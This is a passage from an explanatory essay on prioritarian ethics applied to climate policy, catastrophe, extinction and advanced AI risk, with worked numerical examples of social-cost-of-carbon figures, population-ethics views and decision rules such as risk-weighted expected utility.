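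| Falls 1% a year | $3,660 | $2,732 (−1.0%) | $4,111 (−1.4%) |

Priority multiplies the utilitarian figure by

(well-being of those who pay / well-being of those protected)^γ.

With growth, the people protected are about 1.7 times as well off as those who pay, so the figure falls by two-fifths. With decline, they are about two-thirds as well off, so it rises by half. If every later generation is better off than the present one, prioritarian weighting gives all future damage less weight, so the prioritarian social cost of carbon is lower than the undiscounted utilitarian one.

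Adler and Treich find the same pattern in a model of two generations that share a fixed stock of resources. Whatever the first generation doesn't consume earns a return, and cutting emissions is one way to invest. If investments double in value and α is 0.5, a utilitarian planner gives the second generation four times as much consumption as the first. A prioritarian planner with γ at 1 gives it only twice as much, and as γ grows without limit, the two generations' consumption approaches equality.

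Some economists defend discounting well-being because an impartial utilitarian might otherwise demand enormous sacrifices from people today. Prioritarians can avoid such demands by giving extra weight to the worse off, without treating anyone's date of birth as morally important. But the same weighting makes them less willing to pay for emissions cuts.

### A small chance of decline can reverse the result

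In a chapter of Adler and Norheim's *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Ferranna and Fleurbaey (2022) similarly conclude that prioritarians tend to support more lenient climate policies than undiscounted utilitarians do, on the assumptions that climate economists routinely make. This result depends on economic and social progress, and it weakens if a climate catastrophe could endanger the living conditions of future generations, or of the poorest people among them.

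A little risk is enough to make the distinction between ex post and ex ante prioritarianism matter. In the example, it matters if the $1,000 loss is certain but nobody knows whether the next century will bring the growth or the decline in the table.

| Chance of decline | Undiscounted utilitarian | Ex post prioritarian | Ex ante prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $138 | $83 | $83 |
| 1% | $164 | $123 | $99 |
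| 10% | $397 | $486 | $255 |
| 30% | $916 | $1,292 | $673 |

If the chance of decline is above about 4%, the ex post prioritarian would pay more than the utilitarian. Growth is still far more likely at that point, but a dollar is worth so much more to people in the declining world that even a small chance of decline largely determines the result. The ex ante prioritarian would pay less than the utilitarian at every probability in the table, because future people's expected well-being is still higher than that of people today.

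Adler and Treich report a more general version of this result for a planner deciding how much to save for an uncertain future. Under fairly broad assumptions, an ex ante prioritarian saves less than a utilitarian. An ex post prioritarian saves more than an ex ante one and, if priority is strong enough, more than the utilitarian too. Anyone who wants to justify climate precaution by giving priority to the worse off therefore needs the ex post form, even though it conflicts with people's expected interests.

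Future poverty can have the same effect as decline, even if the average person becomes rich. Suppose the $1,000 loss would fall on farmers who still consume only $2,000 a year a century from now. If people who consume $10,000 a year pay to prevent it, a utilitarian would have them give up to $5,000, and a prioritarian with γ at 1 would have them give up to about $10,800. If people who consume $1,000 a year pay instead, the figures drop to $500 and $250, and the prioritarian is again more lenient.

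The policy also has to benefit the future poor. In one version of Adler and Treich's two-generation model, one person in the second generation receives everything that generation consumes and another gets nothing. A prioritarian planner may then leave the second generation less in total than the first consumes, because any extra saving would benefit only the rich person. Future poverty is a reason to cut emissions to the extent that the cuts protect poor people from drought, heat or hunger, but it is not a reason to make the future richer in general.

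A catastrophe might also prevent future people from existing. *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020) models the economy and the climate with a risk of human extinction. Low aversion to inequality usually favoured the most ambitious climate policy, but in some cases the effect was reversed. In the model, stronger aversion makes sacrifices by the present generation count for less, but it also makes reducing the risk of extinction less valuable, so the net effect can go either way. *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023), by the same team, found that people with very different degrees of inequality aversion should favour immediate action.

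### Estimates of the social cost of carbon

Two years after their article, Adler and Treich quantified the difference with four colleagues in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon* (Adler, Anthoff and colleagues, 2017). They used RICE, a model of the economy and climate that divides the world into regions, to compare an undiscounted prioritarian with a utilitarian who discounts well-being by 1% a year. They chose a discounting utilitarian because discounted utilitarianism was the dominant approach in climate policy. Their central value for both α and γ was 1. They set the zero point at $500 of consumption a year, near the World Bank's extreme poverty lines of $1.25 and later $1.90 a day.

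The cost of a ton of carbon depends on who pays for the cuts, because a dollar matters less to a rich person. Adler and colleagues therefore calculated it for four cases: payers in the United States, payers in Africa, every region paying in proportion to its consumption, and a version that ignored differences between regions. In all four, the prioritarian figure was higher than the discounted utilitarian one whenever α was 0.5 or more, though the gap narrowed as α rose. With American payers, the prioritarian figure ranged from $2,000 to $5,100 per ton depending on α, compared with $300 to $2,000 for the discounted utilitarian one. The figures were much lower with African payers.

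These results don't contradict the theory, because the comparison changes two things at once. Dropping the discount on well-being raises the social cost of carbon, and adding priority usually lowers it when the payers are worse off than the people they protect. In the example with 2% growth, a utilitarian who discounts well-being at 1% would give up $51 to prevent the $1,000 loss. Dropping the discount raises that to $138, and adding priority lowers it to $83. So the prioritarian is stricter than the discounted utilitarian here only because they don't discount future well-being.

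The study did confirm that giving priority to the worse off can protect the present generation from extreme demands. When α was zero, so that a dollar was worth the same to everyone, an undiscounted utilitarian calculation gave extreme costs per ton. Setting the priority parameter γ to only 0.3 prevented this.

A social cost of carbon of several thousand dollars per ton doesn't show that the United States should spend that much to avoid a ton. Adler and colleagues point out that sending the money to a poorer region might do more good. Suppose the social cost is $3,000 per ton if Americans pay and $150 if Africans pay. Spending $500 of American money to avoid a ton is then much better than doing nothing. But a dollar is worth 20 times as much in Africa, so giving the $500 to people there would do over three times as much good as avoiding the ton. Ignoring any money lost in the transfer, the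 emissions cut is the better use of the money only if it costs less than $150 per ton. Where large transfers are politically impossible, expensive cuts may still be the best option.

RICE was also a poor test of precaution. It assumed economic growth in every region, left out inequality within regions and treated the damage from each ton of emissions as certain. These three limits, which Adler and colleagues acknowledge, exclude most of the situations in which priority for the worse off would strengthen the case for emissions cuts.

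### Weighing rich and poor regions

Modest warming can harm the poor while raising the world's total income. In *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice*, the philosopher Carl Knight uses estimates that Robert Mendelsohn and colleagues published in 2006. The estimates cover only effects on markets and divide countries into four groups with equal populations. They are old and a weak guide to the actual damage, but they show how prioritarian weighting works.

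| Countries | Effect of 2°C of warming per year | Share of the group's income |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | −$21.9 billion | −0.34% |
| Second quarter | −$7.8 billion | −0.05% |
| Third quarter | +$25.6 billion | +0.07% |
| Richest quarter | +$56.7 billion | +0.04% |

The world as a whole gains $52.6 billion a year, but Knight judges that the change makes things worse. He divides each group's gain or loss by its income, and also gives more weight to people who are badly off through no fault of their own. The percentages in the table already add up to a loss, so he would reach the same conclusion without the extra weight.

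The verdict doesn't require prioritarianism either. A utilitarian who sets α at 1 also cares about percentage changes in income, because 1% more income then adds as much to a poor person's well-being as to a rich person's. Knight uses income to represent how well off people are overall, which makes an ordinary utilitarian concern for the poor look like a special priority for them. A prioritarian would add further weight to the losses of the poorest quarter.

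Many climate models give the poor less weight than utilitarianism does. They use "Negishi weights", which count the well-being of people in rich countries more heavily, so that a dollar has the same value everywhere. With these weights, Mendelsohn's 2°C of warming would be an improvement. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, used RICE to compare Negishi weights with a utilitarian calculation that counts everyone equally. If every country must charge the same carbon price and countries can't send each other money, the best price in 2025 is about 15% higher under the utilitarian calculation than with Negishi weights. If prices can differ, rich countries pay more and poor ones less under the utilitarian calculation, and total emissions over time are 21% lower than with Negishi weights.

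Equal weighting doesn't necessarily lead to stricter policy. A uniform carbon price also imposes costs on poor countries, and Lang shows that the best price could be lower if those countries suffered less from warming, or if a higher price made them cut emissions much more and so bear more of the cost. The uniform price is higher in the simulations mostly because of Africa, which has the highest damages and the fastest population growth, and whose best price is more than twice that of the United States. Lang didn't test prioritarian weights. They would give still more weight to Africans harmed by warming, but also to Africans who pay for the cuts today, because in the model they are poorer than their descendants.

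Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026), in *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*, compared utilitarian and prioritarian policies using a model called JUSTICE. The prioritarian policies cut emissions more deeply in every standard scenario of population and economic growth, and rich regions made more of the cuts. The apparent conflict with Ferranna and Fleurbaey's finding can be explained by the published welfare formula for JUSTICE, which gives priority to poorer regions within the same year and uses ordinary discounting to compare years. The priority therefore doesn't reduce the weight given to richer future generations, and this removes the main reason for leniency.

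JUSTICE also searches for policies that perform well on several goals at once, including a limit on temperature. The ambition of the chosen policy depends on how people trade off these goals, as well as on how much priority they give to the worse off. Biswas and colleagues found that such ethical choices explained more than half of the variation in emissions cuts by 2050, while uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions mattered least.

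### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from climate change can be unlimited when the risk has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

Suppose there is a 1% chance of catastrophe. There is a 0.5% chance that consumption will halve, a 0.25% chance that it will fall to a quarter, a 0.125% chance that it will fall to an eighth, and so on without end. With α at 1, an extra dollar is worth two, four and eight times as much in these cases as it is today. Multiplying each probability by the value of a dollar gives

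0.5% × 2 + 0.25% × 4 + 0.125% × 8 + … = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + …,

which has no finite total. The expected value of an extra dollar in that future is unlimited, so people today should give up almost everything to provide it. If each further halving were only a quarter as likely as the one before, the same 1% chance of catastrophe would contribute just 0.03.

Adler and Treich explain that a utilitarian can avoid the theorem's conclusion in two ways. One is to assume that consumption can't fall all the way to zero, which excludes the worst outcomes from the list. The other is to use a measure of well-being on which an extra dollar has a large but finite value even to someone who has nothing.

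Neither is enough for a prioritarian who uses the Atkinson form. A dollar's moral value is its effect on well-being multiplied by the weight on the person who receives it, and that weight becomes infinite at the zero point. A floor under consumption doesn't help if the floor is also the zero point, as it would be if both were at subsistence. With the zero point at $500 and α and γ at 1, the value of a dollar to someone near that level, relative to its value to someone on $10,000, grows without limit as the poorer person's consumption falls toward $500.

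| Consumption of the poorer person | Utilitarian ratio | Prioritarian ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5 | 11 |
| $505 | 19.8 | about 6,000 |
| $501 | 20.0 | about 30,000 |

A fall from $505 to $501 hardly matters to a utilitarian, but it makes a dollar five times as valuable to a prioritarian. The problem can arise even without a fat tail. If a catastrophe is equally likely to leave people's well-being anywhere between 0 and 1, the average weight on them is 2 when γ is 0.5 and infinite when γ is 1 or more.

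If γ is at least 1 and people could fall to zero well-being, prioritarian weighting again leads to the same choice as maximin, however small the chance of the fall. If no policy rules out the fall, every policy has an expected value of minus infinity, so a one-in-two chance of the disaster ranks equally with a one-in-a-thousand chance, just as Buchak's emissions policies ranked equally under maximin.

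A prioritarian can prevent this by setting the zero point below every possible outcome, but doing so gives less priority to people who are merely very poor. With a zero point of $100 instead of $500, a dollar is worth about 56 times as much to someone on $505 as to someone on $10,000. It is also hard to say how low the zero point should be for an unprecedented disaster. Adler and colleagues only had to keep theirs below the lowest average consumption of any region. A calculation for individuals would need a lower one, since some people already live on less than $500 a year.

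Keeping γ below 1 makes the loss finite, though small benefits to people at zero still have infinite weight. A more thorough solution is to replace the Atkinson form with one whose weights are always finite. Adler and Treich mention the function *g*(*v*) = −e^(−*bv*), where *b* is a positive number that sets the strength of priority. In the restrict-or-proceed example with *b* at 0.05, Restrict is better when the chance of catastrophe is above about 17%. If the catastrophe leaves people at 0 instead of 5, this threshold falls only to 13%. With the Atkinson form and γ at 1, the same change lowers the threshold from 31% to zero.

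This function doesn't need a zero point, but it is sensitive to the units of well-being. Doubling every number in the example, with *b* unchanged, lowers the threshold from 17% to 3%, although nobody's situation has changed. Adler and Treich think this is a strong reason to prefer the Atkinson form. For catastrophic risk, however, finite weights seem worth the trouble of fixing the units. A prioritarian whose conclusion depends on infinite weights has given up the main advantage over maximin, which is that probabilities and costs still matter.

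### Stricter for whom?

With finite weights, giving priority to the worse off supports stricter climate policy when the people protected are likely to be worse off than the people who pay. Rapid emissions cuts paid for by rich countries meet this condition if they protect poor people from severe harm. A uniform carbon price that slows development in poor countries may not meet it, especially if their citizens will be much richer by the time the climate damage occurs.

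Under climate policy, people today pay to protect people in the future, whereas in the restrict-or-proceed example the same people bore the burden and received the protection. If steady growth makes future people richer, prioritarians should support weaker measures than undiscounted utilitarians, though often stronger ones than economists who discount future well-being. Ex post prioritarianism supports stricter measures than undiscounted utilitarianism if the chance that future people will be poorer than those who pay today is large enough. In the example with γ at 1, a chance of about one in 25 was enough.

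## Does prioritarian weighting count mass death or extinction as specially bad?

Many people think a disaster that killed everyone together would be worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. Prioritarianism does not by itself imply this, because its formula weights each person's well-being separately and adds up the results.

Suppose a society must accept either a 1% chance that all eight billion people die or the certain death of 80 million, whom a lottery will select. Leave out later generations for now, and put everyone who dies at 5 and everyone who survives at 100. The ex post value of the 1% gamble is

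0.01 × 8 billion × *g*(5) + 0.99 × 8 billion × *g*(100)
= 80 million × *g*(5) + 7.92 billion × *g*(100),

which is also the value of the 80 million certain deaths. An ex post prioritarian is therefore indifferent, whatever the value of γ. The weight on each death depends on how badly off the victim is, and the number of other people who die in the same event makes no difference. An ex ante prioritarian is indifferent too, because everyone has a 1% chance of dying either way.

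This is consistent with the low thresholds for Restrict in the earlier example, where people risked a loss for a gain. Here neither option offers a gain, and both have the same expected number of people at each level.

### Aversion to catastrophe as such

In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) compare risks with the same expected number of deaths. They call a planner catastrophe averse if the planner prefers the risk whose death toll is less spread out. The US President and Vice President show this attitude by flying separately, which makes it more likely that one of them dies but much less likely that both do.

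The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example that favours the opposite attitude. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that they all die, and otherwise they all live. Each person's risk of dying is 25% in both cases, but flying together almost eliminates the prospect of bereavement.

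Sunstein imagines three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. He would give priority to the first, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. That seems right, but much of the difference would be harm to the survivors, whose economy and government might collapse, and to their descendants. Ordinary prioritarians already count that harm. Catastrophe aversion adds a separate penalty for many people dying at once.

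Adler and Treich explain how an ex post prioritarian could include such a penalty. The planner adds up everyone's moral value in each outcome, applies a second concave function to the total, and then averages over the outcomes. Suppose the planner scores outcomes from 0 (everyone dies) to 1 (everyone lives) and takes the square root of each score. The outcome with 80 million certain deaths then has a value of √0.99, or about 0.995. The gamble has a value of 0.99, so it is worse. The economists Bommier and Zuber proposed a different rule, which multiplies terms for each person instead of adding them. In its catastrophe-averse version, saving one person matters more when others are dying.

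Fleurbaey's rule has the opposite effect. When γ is 2, the death of 80 million people while everyone else lives is as bad as having everyone at a level of about 84, because the rule penalises the inequality between victims and survivors. A 1% chance that everyone dies lowers the expected level only to about 99.

| Rule | Chance of everyone dying that is as bad as 80 million certain deaths |
|---|---|
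| Utilitarian, ex ante or ex post prioritarian | 1% |
| Ex post prioritarian with the square-root step | 0.5% |
| Fleurbaey, γ = 2 | About 17% |

A 17% chance of everyone dying amounts to more than 1.3 billion expected deaths. Few people would accept that risk to save 80 million, even if they dislike inequality. Fleurbaey can reply that the example leaves out later generations. The square-root rule is also awkward, because it would require Schelling's family to fly on four separate planes and because, like Fleurbaey's rule, it depends on people whom the decision does not affect.

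### Keeney's conflict between fairness and catastrophe aversion

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with sharing risks fairly. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney showed that anyone who prefers individual risks to be more equal must be risk-prone about the number of deaths, which is the reverse of catastrophe aversion.

The case of two people shows why. Let them have independent chances *p*₁ and *p*₂ of dying, let *S* be the sum of the two chances, and let *u*(*k*) be the value of an outcome with *k* deaths. The expected value is

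(1 − *S*) × *u*(0) + *S* × *u*(1) + *p*₁*p*₂ × [*u*(0) − 2*u*(1) + *u*(2)].

If a planner shifts risk from one person to the other and keeps *S* fixed, only *p*₁*p*₂, the chance that both die, changes. It is highest when the risks are equal. With risks of 20% and 0%, there is no chance that both die, but with 10% each, there is a 1% chance. A planner who prefers equal risks must therefore think the expression in square brackets is positive, which means preferring an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death.

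The theorem assumes the risks are independent. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, they share the risk equally and cannot both die, so the planner can be fair and still avoid a catastrophe. For threats to all of humanity, these two goals conflict mainly when a precaution concentrates the danger. A regulator who confines trials of a hazardous technology to one city makes a worldwide disaster less likely, but the people of that city bear most of the risk.

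### What people prefer in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed surveys that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results they list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, a preference for the risk with the more variable death toll. Three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), an early test of Keeney's question, found aversion to catastrophe. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of 118 people would rather sacrifice one anonymous person in a group of 100 than let everyone in the group face an independent 1% risk of death. But in a later replication, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. In a survey of 222 people about accidents on the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought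 the single accident was worse.

Some of these results probably reflect a concern for fairness. In one experiment, people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could divide it equally, leaving everyone with a 10% risk of death, or unequally, leaving half the islanders with a 5% risk and the other half with 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, which made the death toll slightly more variable. They nearly always preferred the option they considered fairer, so they may not have cared about that variability at all.

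People's answers also depend on how a question is worded. In a problem about an epidemic that threatens 600 people, 72% chose a certain result over a gamble when the results were described as lives saved. When the same results were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Most of the surveys also involved fewer than 1,000 lives, and there is evidence that people become less sensitive to each extra death as the numbers grow. The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that the public does not want catastrophe-averse rules for transport accidents, but weak evidence about how people would want governments to treat the possible death of billions.

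Some European regulators limit how often accidents of a given size may happen. Such a limit is catastrophe averse if an accident that kills ten times as many people must be more than ten times rarer. Rheinberger and Treich cite a proof that following one of these limits amounts to a worst-case rule, in which the regulator judges each policy only by the accident size at which the policy does worst against the limit. They object that the limits have no good theoretical basis.

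### People who never exist

Extinction would also prevent later generations from existing. The legal scholar Richard Posner left this out when he valued preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion by multiplying 12 billion deaths by $28 million each.

Priority to the worse off cannot fill the gap. A child who dies at five has had a short life, and a prioritarian gives extra weight to saving that child. Someone who never exists is not badly off and has no level of well-being, so priority gives them no claim. As Francis (2022) notes in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, Parfit thought that his prioritarian principles did not apply when different people would exist in different outcomes. A prioritarian needs a further principle for those cases, and there are three main candidates:

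- **Total prioritarianism** adds up *g*(*v*) − *g*(*n*) for everyone who ever lives, where *n* is the level of a neutral life, one exactly as good as never existing.
- **Average prioritarianism** divides the sum of *g*(*v*) by the number of people.
- **Critical-level prioritarianism** adds up *g*(*v*) − *g*(*c*), where *c* is the level above which an extra person makes the world better. This level is usually higher than *n*.

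In the following example, 10 billion people are alive now and 90 billion more may live later. The function *g* is the square root, which corresponds to a γ of 0.5. A neutral life is at 4 and the critical level is 25. The zero point is below both, as Adler and Treich recommend. Total and critical-level values are in billions.

| Outcome | People alive now | Later people | Total | Average | Critical-level |
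|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | 36 | None | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| Full lives, no children | 64 | None | 60 | 8 | 30 |
| Good future | 64 | 64 | 600 | 8 | 300 |
| Poor future | 64 | 16 | 240 | 4.4 | −60 |
| Miserable future | 64 | 1 | −30 | 1.7 | −330 |

On the total view, sudden extinction is worse than a good future by 560. Only 20 comes from cutting short the lives of people alive now, and the other 540 comes from the loss of later generations. Extinction is therefore far worse than mass death because many more good lives are lost. A total utilitarian, who gives no extra weight to the worse off, reaches the same conclusion.

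Under average prioritarianism, nothing is lost if everyone lives out a full life and nobody has children, because the average is 8 with or without the later people. This view has other problems. It requires a planner to know how well off everyone in the past was, and it implies that adding people whose lives are worse than never existing can improve a world, as long as everyone else is even worse off.

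The views disagree most about the poor future, in which later people have lives worth living but well below the critical level. A total prioritarian prefers it to extinction, while average and critical-level prioritarians prefer extinction. All three think extinction is better than the miserable future.

### Which population view is least bad?

Total views imply that for any world of very happy people, there is a better one with a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) explains that a critical level above the neutral level avoids it, because adding people with such lives then makes the world worse.

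Giving priority to the worse off makes a related problem more serious. With a neutral life at zero and the square-root formula, ten people at 49 are worth 70 and five people at 100 are worth only 50. The total prioritarian therefore prefers the larger population, although it contains less well-being and everyone in it is worse off. Utilitarians avoid this result, because 490 is less than 500. Francis argues that prioritarians can't easily escape it by rejecting the total formula:

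1. Two people at 50 and just under 50 are better than one at 100 and another just above zero, because a prioritarian will accept a tiny loss in total well-being to help the worse off.
2. If spreading less well-being over more people is never better, one person alone at 100 is at least as good as the two people at about 50.
3. It follows that one person alone at 100 is better than that person together with someone just above zero. Adding a life worth living, which harms nobody, has made the world worse.

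A critical-level prioritarian accepts the last step. But this view also ranks some populations whose lives are all worth living below others whose lives are all worse than never existing, which is at least as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion. In the example, 90 billion people at 16 have a critical-level value of −90 billion, while 10 billion people at 1 have −40 billion.

Philosophers still disagree about how much this counts against prioritarianism. In *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, Brown (2007) argues that the simplest form of prioritarianism is untenable when population size varies, and proposes revisions. Holtug, after earlier doubts, came to think that prioritarianism is the more plausible view even in population ethics.

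### Extinction in the restrict-or-proceed example

To apply these views to the restrict-or-proceed example, suppose the catastrophe leaves the 10 billion people alive now at 5 and prevents the other 90 billion from existing. Restriction may last forever, keeping all 100 billion people at 40, or for one generation, after which the technology is safe and later people still reach 100. The table gives the chance of catastrophe above which Restrict is better.

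| View | Restrict forever | Restrict for one generation |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 63% | 6.3% |
| Total prioritarian | 46% | 4.6% |
| Average prioritarian | 47% | 4.7% |
| Critical-level prioritarian | 70% | 7.0% |

The length of the restriction matters much more than the choice of view. A permanent restriction deprives later people of the benefits, so counting them strengthens the case against it as well as the case for it. A temporary restriction takes nothing from later people and makes them more likely to exist, so counting them lowers the thresholds to a tenth of their previous level. A larger future population would lower them further.

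The critical-level threshold is the highest because that view in effect treats each missing person as if they lived at 25, while the total view treats them as if they lived at 4. The choice of critical level, on which there is no agreement, can therefore outweigh the effect of the priority weighting.

Climate models give similar results. *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?*, from the Paris School of Economics, describes a model in which emissions affect the chance of a catastrophe. A strong preference for a large population always led to more ambitious policy. When that preference was strongest, the model almost always selected a 2°C limit, even if the risk was low. Méjean and colleagues also found that valuing population size reduces the amount of carbon people should emit, though it makes almost no difference when aversion to inequality is extremely high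 or extremely low.

All the prioritarian figures in the table use the ex post form. The ex ante form is hard to apply here because it is unclear what expected well-being to assign to someone who may never exist. Work by the economist Dean Spears supports the ex post critical-level rule by showing that, given some basic assumptions, the rule is equivalent to the principle that better lives should go to the possible people who are more likely to exist.

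### Who would be worst off if AI is delayed or goes wrong?

Delaying advanced AI would harm old and sick people most if the technology could save them. Someone with a 20% chance of dying each year has a 67% chance of dying during a five-year delay, compared with well under 1% for a healthy 20-year-old. Giving priority to the worse off may therefore seem to favour developing the technology faster.

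That depends on who counts as worse off. Francis, like many prioritarians, considers well-being over a whole life, and measures it in equivalent years of good life. In the following invented example, successful AI doubles the normal lifespan of 80 years, and delaying AI makes it safe.

| Person | AI kills everyone now | AI is delayed | AI succeeds now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy child of 5 | 5 | 160 | 160 |
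| Dying child of 5 | 5 | 10 | 160 |
| Dying adult of 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

With γ at 1, every doubling of lifetime well-being has the same moral value. The healthy child loses five doublings if AI kills everyone and gains nothing from an earlier launch. The dying adult gains one doubling if AI succeeds now. In a society of just these two people, a utilitarian would launch if the chance of catastrophe were below 34%, and a prioritarian only if it were below 17%. If the child were the one dying instead, the prioritarian threshold would rise to 40%. These thresholds would be much lower in a real population, because healthy people vastly outnumber those who would die during a short delay.

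Lifetime priority therefore weakens the case for faster progress on behalf of the old, who have already had long lives, and strengthens it for children with fatal diseases. People in severe poverty also have a strong claim, since 60 years at half the quality of a good life might count as only 30, but faster progress helps them only if it reaches them. Giving priority to people who are badly off now, instead of over their whole lives, would put more weight on an old person in pain. Even then, the catastrophe would do far more harm to the young.

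Future people might be worse off than any of these. Vredenburgh objects to a definition of existential threat that covers extinction and serious loss of autonomy but leaves out low well-being. If AI systems compete with people for resources, humanity could survive with average well-being so low that she considers the outcome on a par with extinction.

The population view determines how low everyone's wellbeing must be for a world to be exactly as bad as extinction. In the example with 100 billion people, if everyone lives at the same level, that level is about 4.1 on the total view, 5 on the average view and 22 on the critical-level view. A critical-level prioritarian could therefore agree with Vredenburgh even if people's lives were still well worth living, whereas a total-view prioritarian could agree only if their lives were barely better than never existing.

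Prioritarian weighting also gives misery more weight relative to happiness. If a neutral life has a wellbeing level of 4, a total utilitarian thinks one extra life at 64 makes up for 20 extra lives at 1, while a total prioritarian with a γ of 0.5 thinks it makes up for only six. The weighting therefore strengthens the case against an AI future in which people survive in misery more than it strengthens the case against extinction, because most of the people extinction would affect would never exist to be badly off.

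## Should the extra weight go to worse scenarios instead of worse-off people?

Buchak's alternative to prioritarianism gives extra weight to a choice's worse possible outcomes, regardless of who is harmed. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she distinguishes two attitudes that could justify this. When people who are averse to ambiguity can't assign exact probabilities, they decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. People who avoid risk give more weight to worse scenarios even when they know the exact probabilities. She argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for both the precautionary principle and Rawls's difference principle, because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter to their supporters.

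### Judging by the least favourable probability

The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised the standard illustration of ambiguity aversion. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether red or black wins. No single probability can explain both preferences. Preferring the first urn when red wins suggests they think red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn, and preferring it when black wins suggests they think the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

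Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, set out a rule that fits these choices. The chooser starts with a set *C* of probability distributions, works out an option's expected utility under each one, and keeps the lowest figure:

min over *P* in *C* of Σₛ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*s*),

where *u*(*s*) is the utility of the option's outcome in state *s*. The best option is the one whose lowest figure is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about preferences, including one they call uncertainty aversion. It requires that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. With the second urn, people can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on. That gives them an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

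In the restrict-or-proceed example, the rule compares the 40 for Restrict with the lowest expected utility of Proceed.

| Range for the chance of catastrophe | Highest expected utility of Proceed | Lowest expected utility of Proceed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 30% | 99.05 | 71.5 | Proceed |
| 10% to 70% | 90.5 | 33.5 | Restrict |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 5 | Restrict |

The rule gives the same answer as maximin when the probability has no known bounds, and the same answer as expected utility when the probability is known exactly. It therefore suits bounded uncertainty better than maximin does. But the rule evaluates Proceed only at the highest probability of catastrophe in the range. An official who thinks that probability is between 0.1% and 64% has to choose Restrict, even though Proceed has the higher expected utility at nearly every probability in that range.

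A less pessimistic rule, named after Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest figures. If the range is 10% to 70% and the highest figure gets weight α, Proceed is worth 90.5α + 33.5(1 − α). This exceeds Restrict's 40 when α is above about 0.11, so only a very pessimistic chooser would pick Restrict.

Hurwicz originally applied the weights to an option's best and worst outcomes, without probabilities. In restrict-or-proceed, that version favours Restrict if the worst outcome gets more than 63% of the weight. This matches the expected-utility threshold because, with two outcomes, the weight works like a probability. With more than two, it ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz was less interested in this formula than in the class of rules that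 depend only on the best and worst outcomes.

Some theorists deny that ambiguity aversion is a rational response to missing probabilities. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees and proposes that people should aim for robust choices instead. He accepts that what counts as robust depends on the context, so people who choose this way will sometimes violate the usual standards of consistency.

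### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's own rule starts with an option's worst outcome and adds the value of each possible improvement on it. To apply it, list the outcomes from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ, and let *P*ᵢ be the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as *x*ᵢ. The risk-weighted expected utility is then

*u*(*x*₁) + Σᵢ *r*(*P*ᵢ) × [*u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)], for *i* from 2 to *n*.

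The function *r* represents the chooser's attitude to risk. It never decreases, and it leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with a 50% chance counts as if it had a 25% chance, so better scenarios get less weight.

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), Buchak illustrates the formula with a trip to the beach. The trip has a utility of 2 if the weather is cold (20% likely), 3 if it is warm (40%) and 6 if it is hot (40%). A person is sure of at least 2, has an 80% chance of at least 1 more, and has a 40% chance of a further 3. The expected utility is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the value falls to 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

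In restrict-or-proceed, people who proceed are sure of at least 5 and have a 1 − *p* chance of gaining another 95. With the squared function, Proceed is worth

5 + 95 × (1 − *p*)²,

which is less than 40 when *p* is above about 39%. Other exponents give other thresholds.

| Risk function | Weight on the worse half of scenarios | Restrict is better above |
|---|---|---|
| *p* (expected utility) | 50% | 63% |
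| *p*^1.5 | 65% | 49% |
| *p*² | 75% | 39% |
| *p*^2.5 | 82% | 33% |
| *p*^10 | 99.9% | 9.5% |

As the exponent grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin, which treats the worst case as if it were certain. Moderate exponents only modestly increase the weight on very unlikely disasters. With *p*^2.5, a worst case with a 1% chance gets about 2.5% of the weight, and one with a one-in-a-million chance gets about 2.5 millionths. A society that used this function would therefore pay up to about two and a half times as much as an expected-utility maximiser to remove a remote danger.

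### Which attitude supports precaution?

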